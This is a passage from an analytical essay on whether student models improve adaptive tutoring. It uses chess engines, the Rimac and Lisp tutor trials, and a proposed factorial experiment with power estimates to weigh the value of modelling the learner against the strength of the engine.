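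A calculation shows why the last rule makes sense. Suppose a player keeps losing her knights. If she doesn't see the threats, a lesson on spotting them will save ten knights over her next 100 games, and a lesson on checking for threats before each move will save two. If she sees the threats and then forgets them, the figures are reversed. If half the players at her level have the first problem and half have the second, giving everyone the same lesson saves an average of six knights per player. Using a student model that picks the right lesson 80% of the time saves 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

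Suppose that 90% of players at her level forget the threats. Teaching everyone to check before moving saves 9.2 knights on average, so a tutor that relied on the same model, which is right 80% of the time, would do worse than one with no model. If both lessons worked equally well for everybody, even a perfect diagnosis would be useless. A student model is worth having only if the best lesson differs between students and the model is more reliable than assuming that everyone is typical.

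*Realism about user modelling* (Sparck Jones, 1989) questioned the widespread assumption that a richer model of the user is always better. The knight example suggests that when a model of a chess player is only fairly reliable, its output should be combined with what is common at her rating rather than treated as conclusive.

A tutor can also ask students about what they know. Thomson and Mitrovic built a tutor for database design that shows students its estimate of their knowledge and lets them dispute it. Because students often misjudge themselves, the program responds to a dispute by asking a question on the topic, then changes its estimate according to the answer. In an evaluation of an earlier system, CALMsystem, with 25 British pupils aged 10 and 11, those who could negotiate in this way corrected more of the errors in their self-assessments than those who could only look at the model.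 A chess tutor could likewise give a player who insists she understands forks one to solve, which would be quicker than inferring her understanding from a hundred of her games.

### Trials of adaptive teaching

Much of the hope for adaptive tutoring programs comes from the results of human tutoring. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, cites a 1984 estimate by Benjamin Bloom that personal tutoring raises average achievement by as much as two standard deviations. A gain of that size would lift an average student above about 98% of a conventionally taught class. The estimate is very high, and it doesn't isolate the value of modelling the student, because human tutors also motivate students, answer their questions and make sure they do the work.

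Students using the Lisp tutor scored higher on later tests when the program used knowledge tracing to assign extra exercises, but the extra practice could itself explain the gain. In their 1994 study of 20 students, Corbett and colleagues describe one who struggled and needed 98 extra exercises, compared with an average of 11. That student's test results ended up within the range of the others. A fixed course would have stopped after the 64 compulsory exercises, so adaptation should matter most for students like this, but one case can't show how the student would have done without it.

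Two small classroom trials more directly compared versions of Rimac, a tutor that discusses physics problems with high-school students in typed conversations. In the first trial, one version led its 35 students through every step of the reasoning. The other used test scores to let its 37 students skip steps they probably understood. Both groups learned, and neither learned significantly more than the other. Students who already knew a lot finished in 34 minutes with the adaptive version and 46 with the fixed one.

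The second trial, with 73 students, tested whether it helped to update the student model after every answer. Students with the updated model finished about 27% faster, again with no significant difference in learning. However, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller gain that was still large enough to matter to schools.

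The student model was also poor. Excluding the 6% of cases classed as too close to call, it correctly predicted whether an answer would be right or wrong 61% of the time. Always predicting a right answer would have done slightly better, since 63% of those answers were right. The model correctly predicted only 3% of the wrong ones. It probably saved time mainly because it usually predicted success, which led to less discussion. Experiments with another program, AutoTutor, achieved a similar time saving without a student model by replacing half of its conversations with fixed explanations, and students learned as much.

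These trials show that a thorough fixed lesson is hard to beat when every student has time to finish it, not that student models are useless. A club player has only a few hours a week and will never run out of things to learn, so a tutor that saved a quarter of her time could use it to teach her something else. None of the Rimac trials tested whether students would learn more that way.

### Whether the gap between learner and machine matters

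Student models may matter more as the gap in strength between the engine and the learner grows, because a stronger engine's moves depend more on follow-up play that she can't manage and ideas that she hasn't met. The experiments on value-aware advice seem to support this, since moves chosen to suit the player helped weaker players far more than players rated above 2000.

However, those experiments varied the player and kept the engine the same. Weaker players are further below Stockfish in strength, but they are also worse at adapting advice for themselves, and either could explain the result. Go professionals learned from engines far stronger than themselves, so the size of the gap can't be the only factor.

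The difficulty of a lesson depends on how many of its ideas are unfamiliar to the learner, not on how much stronger the engine is than she is. An engine rated 2000 and the latest Stockfish would both detect that a beginner had left her knight undefended, and she would need the same explanation in either case. If she has a 90% chance of knowing each idea, she will know everything she needs for a two-idea explanation 81% of the time, but for a ten-idea explanation only 35% of the time. When she doesn't, the tutor will have to find out which ideas she is missing.

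The proposal is more plausible for ideas unique to the machine. A stronger AlphaZero might well discover plans that depend on more unfamiliar judgements, and a teacher would need to know which of those judgements a grandmaster already shared. Maia-type models can help least with these ideas, because no group of human players has mastered them.

Once an engine reliably catches the mistakes that decide a beginner's games, making it 500 rating points stronger will hardly change her lessons. A better model of the student could still change them, so the next improvement in chess teaching may well come from the student model, even though the engine contributes more in total.

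### An experiment that would decide the question

No study described so far has independently varied the quality of the engine and of the student model and then measured what people learned. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, found far more work on evaluating positions and choosing moves than on collaboration between people and machines. When people perform better with a machine's help, that does not establish that they have learned anything or, as Ciancarini and Pareschi warn, that person and machine complement each other.

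The simplest version of the experiment has four groups. Half of the players would get lessons based on full-strength Stockfish, and half would get lessons based on an engine held to a rating of about 2000. Within each half, some players would get lessons chosen with a model of their own play, and the others would get lessons chosen with a model of a different player of the same rating. Every lesson would then suit some player, and the two kinds would differ only in whether they were fitted to the learner. Comparing personal lessons with random ones would be less informative, because the personal lessons might be better for any player.

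All groups should spend the same time practising, since extra exercises could otherwise pass for good modelling. Three months after the last lesson, the players would face new positions without help, and the researchers would also follow their results in rated games. Suppose the average gains on a 100-point test were:

| | Engine rated 2000 | Full-strength Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Another player's model | 10 | 14 |
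| Her own model | 13 | 22 |

The better engine adds 6.5 points on average and the right student model adds 5.5, so the two would matter about equally. But the student model adds only 3 points with the weaker engine and 8 with the stronger one. This would support the idea that modelling the student matters more as the engine gets stronger. If the student model added the same amount with both engines, the idea would be wrong, at least for these players.

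The comparison depends on how far apart the researchers set the two engine strengths. If the weaker engine were rated 800, the domain model would look all-important, and if it were rated 3000, the domain model would look irrelevant. A fuller experiment would therefore test several engine strengths, each with no student model, with one based only on the player's rating, and with one based on the player's own games and puzzle results. This would show when improving either model stops helping. The experiment should also include enough beginners and experts to compare the two groups.

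The main obstacle is the number of players needed. About 800 would have to finish the four-group version for it to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either the engine or the student model. Testing whether the student model's effect differs by that much between the two engines would take about 3,200. The chess-club experiment with the button that revealed the best move had 216 participants. A large chess website could recruit thousands, but many would probably drop out over three months, and players who found their lessons unsuitable might leave first.

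### How far chess generalises

Chess makes student modelling unusually easy. Every active player has a rating that predicts her results, and an engine can judge almost any move immediately. Chess also provides more data. Maia-2 learned from 9.1 billion positions, while Rimac's developers estimated about 260 pieces of knowledge using tests and conversations from 560 students, collected over four years. Jiao and colleagues note that both skill and knowledge are harder to measure in ordinary language.

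It is harder, though, to infer what a student knows in chess than in school subjects. The Lisp tutor could match each step of a student's program to one of several hundred rules, so an error pointed to a particular rule the student might not have learned. Lichess, by contrast, has billions of moves but hardly any record of why people played them, so chess has excellent models of the next move but much weaker models of what a player knows.

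The methods should therefore carry over best to subjects where computers can record and check each attempt, such as arithmetic, programming and parts of physics. The science tests show that popular wrong answers exist there too, and a model could learn to predict them from past answers without anyone defining a rating. Where students share no common misconception, the teachers' results suggest that good teaching will depend mostly on knowledge of the subject.

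History essays and medical judgement are further from chess. They have no equivalent of Stockfish, so a tutor's advice may be wrong however well it fits the student. Language models that explained chess moves without an engine often criticised good moves and missed bad ones, but an engine could catch these errors. In a subject with no such check, a better model of the domain might help students more than a better model of the student, whereas one would expect the reverse for a beginner at chess.
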